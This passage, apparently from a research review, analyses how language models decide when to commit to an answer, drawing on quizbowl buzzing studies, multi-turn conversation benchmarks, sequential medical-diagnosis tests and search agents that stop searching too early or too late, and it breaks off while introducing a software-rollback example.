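The surviving leaderboard isn't a final ranking either. It is undated and gives 27 June 2026 as the next cut-off for entries. QANTA planned to announce the winning computer systems on 7 July, and its *Efficient Multimodal Question Answering (EMM-QA)* (2026) lists a presentation of the results on 11 July, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. ICML's own page for the workshop, *Efficient Multimodal Question Answering* (2026), lists talks and posters but no competition results. The organisers don't appear to have published a report on the June tournaments, so there are no figures yet on how the agents buzzed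 in live play or whether teams used the new ways to control them.

### Four studies of machine buzzing

The 2019, GRACE, 2025 and 2026 studies used different questions, opponents and scoring rules, so we can't tell from their figures whether machine timing has improved. We can't tell from match results either, because they also depend on knowledge. For example, GPT-4o won all four of its games at one site of the GRACE matches, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. The 2019 study has the cleanest comparison of buzzers because it gave them identical guesses. The 2026 result comes from a single agent whose builders wrote the only detailed account of it.

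| Study | Participants | Scoring | Main timing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) | One guesser with different buzzers, against recorded human play | Expected wins and match points | Average score ranged from −9.98 to 2.19 with the same guesses |
| Sung and colleagues (GRACE) | Three models and 17 human teams, in live matches | Tournament points, with CalScore for confidence | GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more wrong buzzes per match than human teams |
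| *AI, Take the Wheel* (2025 tournaments) | 23 people and 16 agents, in mixed teams | Tournament points | 29.4% of agents' buzzes were wrong, against 20.0% of people's |
| Das and Provath (2026 leaderboard) | One agent, against recorded human buzzes | 1 point for a right buzz, −0.5 for a wrong one | 72.5% of buzzes were right, with a confidence threshold of 90% |

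## Whether the quiz format measures timing or knowledge

GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against human teams in the GRACE matches, according to QANTA's records, although it made more wrong buzzes per match than the human teams did. A model can evidently win at quizbowl by knowing more answers, even if it often buzzes at the wrong time. To draw conclusions about timing, researchers need five further premises:

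1. Each prefix identifies one answer.
2. Later clues are easier, both for people and for machines.
3. Players know the payoffs.
4. A buzz reveals how confident the player is.
5. Human buzz points are a fair reference.

If all five are true, a model that buzzes early with wrong answers is misjudging what it knows. Otherwise, the same buzzes might reflect a badly written clue, an unusual question or a rule the experimenter chose.

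### Whether each prefix identifies one answer

Rodriguez and colleagues maintain that only poorly written questions have more than one viable answer, but editors miss some errors. In *AI Question Writing Guide*, a February 2026 guide for quizbowl writers, Bentley describes using Anthropic's Claude to check a question from PACE's 2025 national championship. Claude found what seems to be a real error, although Bentley couldn't recall any team protesting the question. The error apparently went unnoticed in both editing and play, though one case doesn't show how common such errors are.

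The premise is more doubtful for questions written to mislead models. QANTA describes a 2025 tossup about a rapper, with clues meant to suggest Nas, Kanye West, Machiavelli and the aliases of Tupac Shakur. Strong human players worked out the answer from the full chain of clues, while AI systems often gave confident wrong answers. If people needed the full chain, the first clue may not have been enough to identify the rapper. A wrong guess after the first clue would then be excusable, but high confidence in it would not be, because a player who notices that several answers fit should be unsure of all of them.

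Even when the premise is true, it limits what the format can test. Zhang and colleagues call quiz questions "fully-specified" because the first clue is enough for someone who knows enough about the subject. They call their guessing games, such as the city game, "under-specified" because many answers fit until later clues rule them out. A quiz player waits because of gaps in their knowledge, whereas a player in the city game waits because nobody could know the answer yet. Models can handle one of these situations better than the other. When asked whether the clues were sufficient, Llama 3.1 70B gave confidences that differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the city game and 23 on the TrickMe quiz questions.

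### Whether later clues are easier for machines

Writers order clues from hardest to easiest for people. In Sung and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's accuracy kept rising as it received more clues, but this doesn't establish that the later clues were easier for the model. Each prefix includes all the earlier clues, so accuracy would tend to rise in any order. If a model had an independent 30 percent chance of recognising the answer from each clue, it would be right 30 percent of the time after one clue, 51 percent after two and 66 percent after three, even though all the clues were equally hard. To test whether later clues are easier for a model, researchers would have to show it each clue by itself. The GRACE questions suit this test because every sentence identifies the answer, but the published accuracy figures are for growing prefixes.

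Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, compared what people and machines find difficult. They used Protobowl records from 155 players and collected answers from about 70 AI systems. Their 3,042 test items were prefixes, so one item might contain a question's first clue and the next item its first two. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between skill $s$ and difficulty $d$:

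$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(s-d)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in CalScore. This version assumes that everyone finds the same questions hardest. The researchers therefore gave each player or system five skills, and each item five difficulties with weights $r_k$ that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{5} r_k(s_k-d_k)\Bigr)$$

An item that is easier than another for people can now be harder for a model. People did better than GPT-4 Turbo on items that described fictional characters and events without naming them. Large models often did better than people on historical items, such as one about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle.

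The lead-in about *The Magic Flute* names nobody, and clues of that kind favoured people. By contrast, a GRACE tossup on the 1940s opens with the "Golden Square", a group that led a coup in Iraq. Few players are likely to know when the coup happened, but a model that has learned the relevant Wikipedia article could answer immediately.

The human data in this comparison are weaker than the machine data. Gor and colleagues assumed that a player who answered correctly after two clues would also have been right after three or more, and that a player who answered incorrectly would have been wrong at every earlier point. These assumptions are reasonable, but they guarantee that no player's record gets worse as clues arrive, so the data can't show whether later clues are easier for people.

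More recent results suggest that the difference has become one-sided. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that people's first guesses on bonus questions in the 2025 tournaments were right 42.6 percent of the time. At least one of a team's two agents was right 77.5 percent of the time, and counting the human guess too raised this only to 80.5 percent. When both agents were wrong, people were therefore right only about 13 percent of the time, even though the question writers had tried to include questions where people could make up for the agents' weaknesses. However, the first guesses didn't count towards the score, so people may not have tried as hard. Bonus questions also don't test how difficulty changes from clue to clue.

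Recent models still seem to be bad at judging what people find difficult. Bentley asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a tossup on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and it placed a clue about the actor Kurt Russell after one that was almost certainly easier. ChatGPT 5.2 began its tossups on Eleanor of Aquitaine with so much context that many players would have buzzed at once. Writing questions is different from playing, but a model that can't tell which clues are easy for people will also have trouble predicting when a human opponent will buzz.

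If the clues don't run from hard to easy for a model, an early buzz doesn't necessarily show deep knowledge. Researchers can still judge the decision to buzz by recording the model's guess at every prefix and using its own accuracy to estimate how much the next clue would help. A model has less reason to wait if the remaining clues are harder for it than the earlier ones.

### Memorized questions and questions that are too easy

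GPT-4 answered about 80 percent of the TrickMe questions correctly after 60 percent of the clues. TrickMe was published in 2019, so its questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. Gor and colleagues had the same problem with their Protobowl questions, which had been public since 2011. They couldn't tell whether the strongest models were reasoning well or had been trained on the questions.

GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized TrickMe completely, because it answered only 31 percent of the questions correctly after seeing a fifth of the clues. A model that knew the questions by heart should have recognized most of them from their openings. But GPT-4 may have partially remembered some questions and needed a longer excerpt to recall the answer. Researchers could test this by rewording the clues while keeping the same facts. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had been remembering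 the text.

Easy questions are a problem even if the model has never seen them. If a model knows every answer from the first clue, it should always buzz immediately. A model that judges its confidence carefully would get the same score as one that always buzzes immediately, so the test wouldn't measure whether either can wait.

Easy questions also produce few wrong guesses to study. With all the clues, GPT-4 was wrong on about 6 of every 100 TrickMe questions and 48 of every 100 GRACE questions. If GPT-4 buzzed on 20 percent of its wrong guesses, an estimate of that rate from 100 TrickMe questions would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 6 points from 100 GRACE questions.

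By the 2026 competition, complete questions had become too easy to distinguish the better systems from one another. On QANTA's leaderboard, the five best bonus entries answered between 88.7 and 89.8 percent of the parts correctly. Systems still made mistakes on tossups. The agent that Das and Provath built on GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on more than a quarter of its buzzes. Carroll reports that computers are catching up even on questions designed to exploit their weaknesses, and describes a demonstration match in which QANTA led three of Boyd-Graber's former students by 475 to 185.

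There appear to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on newly written tossups. These models may know many of the answers from the first clue, and ordinary tossups would then be a poor test of their timing.

A model can't have memorized the wording of a new question, but it may already know the facts. A new tossup about Mozart would still rely on information that has been available for centuries. Clues about recent events avoid this problem for a while. One GRACE tossup, on the haka, begins with an incident involving the Spanish and Dutch teams at the 2023 Women's World Cup, which started in July. The GPT-4 version in the study dates from June 2023, so it could not have read about the incident, though it might have guessed the answer from the tournament's location in New Zealand and Australia.

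### Whether adversarial questions exaggerate overconfidence

Choosing questions because a model gets them wrong can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model makes 1,000 guesses, each with 90 percent confidence, and gets 900 right. A question writer keeps the clues for all 100 wrong guesses but for only 100 of the right ones. On the resulting questions, the model is still 90 percent confident but is right only half the time.

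The GRACE writers made this kind of selection using GPT-3.5, so its effect on another model depends on how many mistakes that model shares with GPT-3.5. The table compares accuracy on the two sets, averaged over the whole question. The GPT-4 figures are averages over the five stages that Sung and colleagues report, and the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | TrickMe | GRACE | Difference |
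|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.6% | 30.9% | 41.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 48.3% | 5.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.9% | 47.5% | 6.4 points |

GPT-4's accuracy was much lower on GRACE than on TrickMe, while the other two models did almost equally well on both. We would expect this if the writers had mainly found weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models. But the figures come from two research groups that may have graded answers differently. Sung and colleagues also gave their models similar old questions as examples, which may have helped more on TrickMe than on GRACE. A convincing comparison would test all three models in the same way.

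Adversarial writing can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Nobody wrote the city game to mislead a model, yet each model's stated confidence averaged about 60 percent or higher, while fewer than a fifth of its guesses were right. GRACE also doesn't seem to worsen every model's calibration more than TrickMe does. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether a guess was true, Llama 3.1 70B's calibration error was 37 on GRACE and 36 on TrickMe, and Qwen 2.5 72B's was 32 and 33. Both sets are adversarial, so this doesn't show how the models would do on ordinary questions.

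The organisers of the 2025 tournaments also selected agents on ordinary questions, then had them play on adversarial ones aimed at known weaknesses of AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that they ranked about 60 tossup agents by expected points on 80 questions from a recent tournament-level set and chose the best. The selected agents would probably have done worse in the tournaments than in the ranking even on ordinary questions, because some had ranked highly through luck. Their error rate of 29.4 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would buzz wrongly in ordinary play.

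Ordinary championship questions would offer a better baseline because nobody wrote them to defeat a machine. ACF's statistics for its 2026 national championship cover hundreds of readings per subject. In ten categories, including geography, classical music and American history, players interrupted with a wrong answer on 17 to 23 percent of readings. Researchers could compare current models with these strong players by running the models on the same questions before the questions spread online.

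### Whether players know the payoffs and buzz on confidence

In the GRACE matches, Sung and colleagues did not tell the models the payoffs. They asked for the title of the Wikipedia page that best answered the question, or a best guess if the model was unsure. A fixed threshold also determined when the models buzzed, so their buzzes can't show whether a model would weigh the possible gain and loss sensibly if given the payoffs. Das and Provath built the payoffs into their agent's buzzing rule, but the decision still depended partly on their threshold. In ordinary question answering, Kalai and colleagues and Zong and colleagues found that models respond only partially to stated payoffs.

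Human players know how points are scored but may have other goals. In the survey of fifteen players, the researchers raffled four $25 gift cards among everyone who finished, while the top scorer won only $5 more. A player who cared about the money had a good reason to finish but little reason to time each buzz carefully. A prize for the top scorer can also reward risk-taking, since a safe, middling score doesn't win it. These players were quiz enthusiasts, so pride may have mattered more to them than the prizes.

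A buzz is only indirect evidence of confidence, because it also depends on the player's boldness and on the opponents. Separate buzzing rates for right and wrong guesses, as in the GRACE survey, are therefore useful.

A buzzer can also respond to more than confidence in the current clue. In the software that the GRACE writers used, the buzzer received the guesser's confidence, the sentence number, the length of the text and whether the phrase "10 points" had appeared. It could learn from these that guesses near the end are usually right. This helps the system win games, but it makes good timing weaker evidence that the system can judge what the clues support.

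### Whether people are a fair reference

The people in these studies had practised the skill being tested. Players in the 2025 tournaments averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. A model that times its answers worse than these players may still do better than most people. Calibration varied greatly even among the experienced players in the GRACE matches, so the choice of human teams can change the result of the comparison.

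Researchers can avoid part of this problem by treating people as opponents rather than as a standard for good timing. When people buzzed then determines how risky it is to wait, and researchers judge the model by its expected score. That score still depends on which opponents are in the records, but researchers no longer have to assume that those opponents buzzed at the right time.

Reaction time makes human buzzes slightly late. If a moderator reads three words per second, a one-second reaction time delays a person's buzz by three words. But the models in the GRACE matches could buzz only at the end of each step of about 13 words, so a model that was ready to answer at a random word within a step would have waited about six more words on average. The steps could therefore have delayed the models more than reaction time delayed the people. The 2026 leaderboard has a similar limitation because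 it typically divides a tossup into at most about 20 prefixes.

Models have a different advantage when researchers compute their answers in advance, because they can take as long as they need on each prefix. A person has to think about one clue while listening to the next. The survey removed this pressure by letting people write a guess after each clue, but it also removed the opponents who make waiting risky.

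Races between players also hide when most of them would have buzzed, because the question ends once someone answers correctly. If each of four players independently has a 30 percent chance of knowing the answer by the halfway point, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 76 percent. A human buzz curve based on the first correct answer would therefore make the average player look much faster than they are.

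Replayed games depend on the assumption by Rodriguez and colleagues that the human opponent always answers correctly after a program's wrong interruption. If the actual chance of this is $r$, a wrong buzz changes the margin between the sides by $5+10r$ points, and the break-even confidence is

$$p^*=\frac{5+10r}{15+10r}$$

The break-even confidence for buzzing is 60 percent if the opponent always answers correctly, but 52 percent if the opponent is right only 60 percent of the time. Leaving aside the value of waiting, a program with 55 percent confidence would therefore gain from buzzing against the weaker opponent and lose from buzzing against the stronger one. The assumption that the opponent always answers correctly is probably close to the truth for champions. At the 2026 ACF championship, someone answered correctly on 87 to 99 percent of readings in the same ten categories. The assumption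 is less realistic for the average Protobowl player.

### Controls that would isolate timing

The most useful controls are using new questions, recording guesses at every prefix, comparing results at equal accuracy, shuffling clues and varying penalties. The table shows how far existing studies used the first three.

| Study | Questions | Guesses at every step | Timing compared at equal accuracy |
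|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Past tournament questions kept out of training | Program only | Yes, between buzzers with the same guesser |
| Gor and colleagues | Public since 2011 | Systems only | No, did not test machine buzzing |
| Sung and colleagues | New | Models and fifteen surveyed people | Partly, by separating right and wrong guesses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Existing quiz sets and new guessing games | Models only | No, did not test buzzing |
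| *AI, Take the Wheel* | New | Agents only | No |

None of these studies shuffled the clues or varied the penalty for a wrong buzz.

Researchers can best hold accuracy equal by giving several buzzers the same guesses, but people normally use their own. The 2026 QANTA rule that lets a person buzz on an agent's behalf could avoid this problem. Otherwise, researchers can compare a person and a model at points where their guesses are equally accurate, even if the model reaches that accuracy two clues earlier. They would still have to check whether one side's correct guesses were more often lucky.

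Shuffling the clues would show whether a buzzer responds to the evidence or to how far into the question it is. If the giveaway came first, a player who recognised the answer should buzz immediately, while a buzzer that had learned to discount early guesses might keep waiting. The GRACE questions would need little rewriting because each sentence can stand alone. The *Magic Flute* tossup would need more because its second sentence begins with "That character". The empty hints that Zhang and colleagues tested are the closest existing control, but they used them only in the guessing games.

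An experimenter could vary the penalty by presenting comparable questions that award 10 points for a right buzz and deduct 0, 5 or 15 points for a wrong one. Counting only the player's own points, the break-even confidence would be 0, 33 or 60 percent. A player who understood the payoffs should give up the least certain buzzes as the penalty rises. Kalai et al. and Zong et al. have varied penalties this way, but only on complete questions, where the model could decline to answer but could not wait for another clue.

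## Deciding when to act in dialogue, diagnosis and agent tasks

A chatbot that writes a program before the user has finished describing it errs much like a quiz player who buzzes too soon. Researchers have studied the decision of when to act in conversation, medical diagnosis and agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, run code or take other actions. In most of these tasks no opponent can answer first, and in some the model can correct an early answer.

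### Early answers in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 fully specified tasks into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user, played by a second language model, then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn. A correct answer ended the conversation, but after a wrong one the model being tested could try again until the user had nothing left to add.

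Fifteen models took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with tasks of six kinds split into pieces across messages. They scored on average 39 percent lower than on the original tasks. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so splitting the tasks had lost little information. The paper gives the drop as 35 percent and as 25 points elsewhere, but every model did worse on every task.

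On coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 in conversations where they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 where they first attempted one in the last fifth. This isn't good evidence that waiting raised the scores, because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have been different from those they answered late.

The rule for ending conversations may also have exaggerated the difference. If a model's first attempt comes on the second turn and is correct, the conversation ends there, which puts the attempt at its very end. If the researchers measured progress by each conversation's actual length, the early groups would contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong.

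In another, more convincing experiment, the researchers had the user repeat all the pieces in one message at the end of a split conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The list contained the same information with or without the earlier turns, so something in those turns lowered the model's score by about 14 points. Its own earlier answers are a likely cause, since the researchers found that models relied too much on their previous wrong attempts.

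Newer models have partly overcome the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) still measured drops of at least 31 percent on split maths problems, but further training recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy in every multi-turn coding test, but losses were larger on maths, database and tool-use tasks.

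### Whether gradual evidence is the problem

Zhang and colleagues found almost no such loss in their guessing games. They gave models the same clues either turn by turn or in a single summary, and accuracy differed by less than one point on average. The largest difference they mention is 2.2 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the yes-or-no game. They suggest their tasks were easier to follow because none involved complicated arithmetic.

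Another possible reason is that the models had no earlier answers to rely on. The example prompts in the paper contain the clues but none of the model's earlier answers. In the conversations about Jay's snowballs, by contrast, a wrong answer stayed in the text the model read before its next attempt.

A medical experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and presented them in two ways. In one, the model saw the diagnostic question at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information, though it could answer at any turn and revise its answer later. In the other, it received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end. The table gives accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions.

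| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42 70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

GPT-5-mini did almost as well when the evidence arrived gradually and the question came last as when it received the whole case at once, so gradual evidence alone did it little harm. It also recovered from its early mistakes, while Med42, a model trained for medicine, often didn't. Under quizbowl rules, neither model could have changed its first answer.

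Across the 11 models in the study, more than 55 percent of answers came in the first two turns. Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. But the models could revise their answers without penalty, so only the instruction to wait discouraged early answers.

### Diagnoses that can't be revised

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEVM, the medical test most like a tossup. It contains 1,050 cases from medical journals, each with about 26 findings that arrive one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or submits one of ten possible diagnoses, which ends the case. Three other language models marked the first finding at which the evidence ruled out all the wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

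Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the nine models tested, submitted a diagnosis before the marked point in 99 percent of cases. Larger models waited more often, but letting them reason before each decision made them much worse. The table's accuracy figures include only cases in which the model gave a diagnosis.

| Model | Early, no reasoning | Early, with reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
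|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

To measure how answering early affected accuracy, the researchers blocked every submission before the marked point. In the cases where a model had originally answered too soon, diagnostic accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

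The marked point was not necessarily the best time to answer. MedEVM has no penalty for waiting, so a model has the best chance of being right if it uses all the evidence, even after the other diagnoses look impossible. The researchers nevertheless count waiting past the marked point as a timing error. Waiting is risky only if the model doesn't know how many findings remain, because a case that ends without a diagnosis counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted too early in only 11 percent of cases, but it failed to give any diagnosis in 60 percent.

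MedEVM also includes a control that the quiz studies lacked, which shuffles the findings that come before the marked point. Shuffling them changed 29 to 53 percent of outcomes, depending on the model. Models that reached the marked point in both orders assigned similar probabilities to the ten diagnoses but often ended with different outcomes, so a model can interpret the same evidence similarly and still make a different decision.

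Feng and colleagues then built a system that resembles a guesser paired with a buzzer. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis, and another checks whether the patient's record supports it. The system also retrieves notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 34 to 85 percent, mainly because it answered far more cases.

The notes may have improved timing more than the separate check did. In a sample of 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered early 15 percent of the time with the full system, 19.5 percent without the check and 47 percent without the notes. Apparent bad timing can partly result from missing information about which evidence would settle the question.

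### Diagnosis when the model has to ask

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave models only a short description of the patient in each of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. Another model, which had the full case file, supplied the results, and the researchers added up the estimated cost of the tests and doctor's visits.

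| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, lower budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The panel gives a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. The comparison with physicians is less informative, because the physicians were generalists working on unusually difficult cases without reference material, and they saw only 56 of the 304 cases.

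With this procedure, o3 was slightly more accurate at less than a third of the cost, so its main problem was choosing poor tests rather than stopping too soon. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

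Accuracy and cost alone can't show when a system should stop. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO costs about $4,800 more per case than the cheaper one and is 5.6 percentage points more accurate, which works out to roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying to diagnose a treatable cancer, but not a condition that will clear up by itself.

Other models do seem to stop asking too soon. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models could request one piece of information at a time. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, which included genetic results needed to choose a treatment. The best model,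 Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent overall.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation doesn't show how much the others would have gained by asking for more, since a better model may both ask more questions and interpret the answers better. Asking also carried some risk, because the benchmark stopped models that made too many invalid requests.

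### Agents that search for too long or too little

An agent can also wait for evidence that will never come. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and sometimes broke it so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents could take up to eight actions per question. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the agent whether the latest result was useful.

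The agents recognised 97 to 100 percent of the broken tool's results as useless, but most kept searching. After five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the software made it answer, it was right on 114.

The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have seemed reasonable. When the researchers added this information, the smaller models did answer, but usually on their last action, in response to the deadline rather than the quality of the evidence. Doubling the limit to 16 mostly doubled the number of searches, without making the agents more successful.

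Stating a price for each search had little further effect on the smaller models. The most reliable remedy was a software rule that forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across tests with working, broken and recovering tools rose from 50 to 60 percent.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes poor confidence from a poor decision about whether to answer, ask or abstain. A model may be unsure and answer anyway. The agents with the broken tool made the opposite mistake. They judged the evidence correctly but didn't act on that judgment.

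Other agents stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of attempts. In the hardest shopping tasks of *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, always by buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages when a better one was further down. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that settled on the first explanation they could defend. An outside program made them continue, although in one run the extra work led back to the original answer.

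These results may conflict less than they seem to. The shopping and research agents stopped when they had something that looked acceptable, while the agents with the broken search tool had found nothing to support an answer. If this explanation is right, an agent could stop too early on one task and too late on another, and averaging its stopping points across tasks would hide both errors.

### Paying to check before acting

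In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) told agents what each check would cost. In one task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look for more information first. Looking it up multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $p_m$ is the chance of being right from memory and $p_r$ the chance after looking it up, the model should look it up when

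$$\gamma p_r\ge p_m$$

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time after looking up the answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it should answer from memory only when its confidence is above 72 percent. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, the threshold drops to 56 percent.

The model's stated confidence was too inaccurate for this calculation. Its expected calibration error was 0.618, but a correction based on other questions reduced this to 0.029. Ding and colleagues put the corrected probability into the prompt, which helped agents judge whether they were uncertain enough to justify checking. This worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

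In another task, the agent had to load a data file in an unknown format. It could test three formatting details separately or run its code immediately. Guessing from the file's name gave the right setting for each detail about 67 percent of the time, so if the three were independent, all three guesses would be right about 30 percent of the time.

Suppose each test leaves the agent with 95 percent of its reward, each run of the code leaves it with 80 percent, and the agent learns nothing from a failed run. Testing all three details first earns an average of 0.69. Running the code first, and testing only if it fails, earns 0.62. If each run instead leaves 95 percent of the reward, running the code first earns slightly more, 0.83 compared with 0.81. Acting before checking can therefore be sensible when a failed attempt reduces the reward only slightly.

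In both this study and the one with the broken search tool, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. The break-even confidence is zero, so the experiments don't test whether an agent will hold back from an action that could do serious damage.

### How an agent's task differs from a quiz

If a model times its buzzes well, will it also know when to act as an agent? The answer depends on six differences.

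| Feature | Quizbowl | Agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evidence | The writer fixes the clues and their order | The agent decides what to look for |
| Reliability of evidence | Clues are supposed to be true | Sources may be wrong or misleading |
| Cost of delay | An opponent may answer first | Waiting uses time or money |
| Payoffs | Players know the rules | Users often leave them unstated |
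| Acceptable answers | Usually one | Often several |
| After a mistake | The buzz stands | Some actions can be undone |

Quiz results are considerably weaker evidence of how a model will do in agent tasks, where it must choose what evidence to gather. A quiz can show that a model recognises when the next clue would help, but not that it can find that clue. For example, o3 ordered many tests for the patient who had drunk hand sanitizer, but none led it to the right diagnosis.

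Unreliable sources weaken it too. Suppose a clue distinguishes *The Magic Flute* from *Turandot* with 90 percent reliability. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the source is worthless and points to either opera at random, the clue's reliability falls to

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=0.82$$

An agent that trusted the source as much as it would trust a quiz clue would be overconfident. In MedEVM, replacing weakly misleading evidence with strongly misleading evidence reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents among misleading sources, distinguishes between evidence that exists and evidence that the agent finds and uses before it answers. An agent that stops early may miss a document that would have corrected its answer.

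The penalty for delay matters less to the inference, because the calculation has the same form. In the two-opera example, the next clue raises the expected score from 2.5 points to 8.5 if no opponent answers, so an agent with the same payoffs should be willing to give up as many as 6 points to see it. But a model that has learned to answer early because its opponents are fast will answer too early when it has none.

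Unstated payoffs are a more serious problem because the agent has to infer how bad a mistake would be. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on health questions that left out important information. The models gave inappropriate answers 5 to 36 percent of the time when the questions contained signs of an emergency, and 73 to 96 percent of the time when they seemed low-risk. The models responded to obvious danger but seldom detected that an ordinary-looking question lacked the facts they needed, an ability that a quiz with known rules doesn't test.

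Having several acceptable answers mainly changes what the agent needs to be confident about. The *CAVEAT* shopper could be certain that a product met the request and still have good reason to look for a better one. It should stop when the likely improvement no longer justifies further searching. We can learn little about this judgment from quiz results, but they are more relevant when any acceptable answer will do.

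Timing that works well in a quiz can be too cautious when an action can be undone. An agent with little confidence in a change can still try it on a test copy of a program if it can restore the original. But this only helps if the agent undoes its mistakes. In the experiments on split conversations, models were free to correct themselves and often failed to do so.

Poor quiz timing predicts performance on other tasks better than good quiz timing does. A model that can't tell its right guesses from its wrong ones when every clue is true is unlikely to do better with unreliable sources. Even a model that can tell them apart needs a different threshold for each task and must know where to look for evidence.

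### Uncertainty that an agent can reduce

Confidence alone also doesn't show whether more evidence would help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that this makes the usual classification of uncertainty unsuitable for agents. That classification separates epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge could not remove.

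One of their examples is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The chatbot can find out which release date the user wants by asking a question, but not if it has to answer immediately. The same uncertainty therefore falls into a different category depending on whether the agent can ask questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose research on missing information in users' requests, follow-up questions that would supply it, and ways to explain uncertainty in words. An agent could tell the user which answers remain possible and what information is needed to choose between them. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a shift from single questions to interactive tasks, and identifies the lack of detailed benchmarks as one obstacle.

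Kirchhof and colleagues' argument fits the theory of when to buzz, since an agent that is 50 percent sure should wait only if it has a useful source to consult. But it isn't a reason to abandon numerical confidence, which they accept is preferable when another program has to apply a threshold, for example before an expensive action.

### An agent that can roll back a software release

Suppose a company releases a new version of its online service, and errors begin to rise. An agent reads the incident logs and can roll the service back to the previous version. If the release caused the errors, a rollback gains 1 unit. If something else caused them, it loses 19 units, because it interrupts customers and leaves the fault in place. Keeping the new version scores zero.

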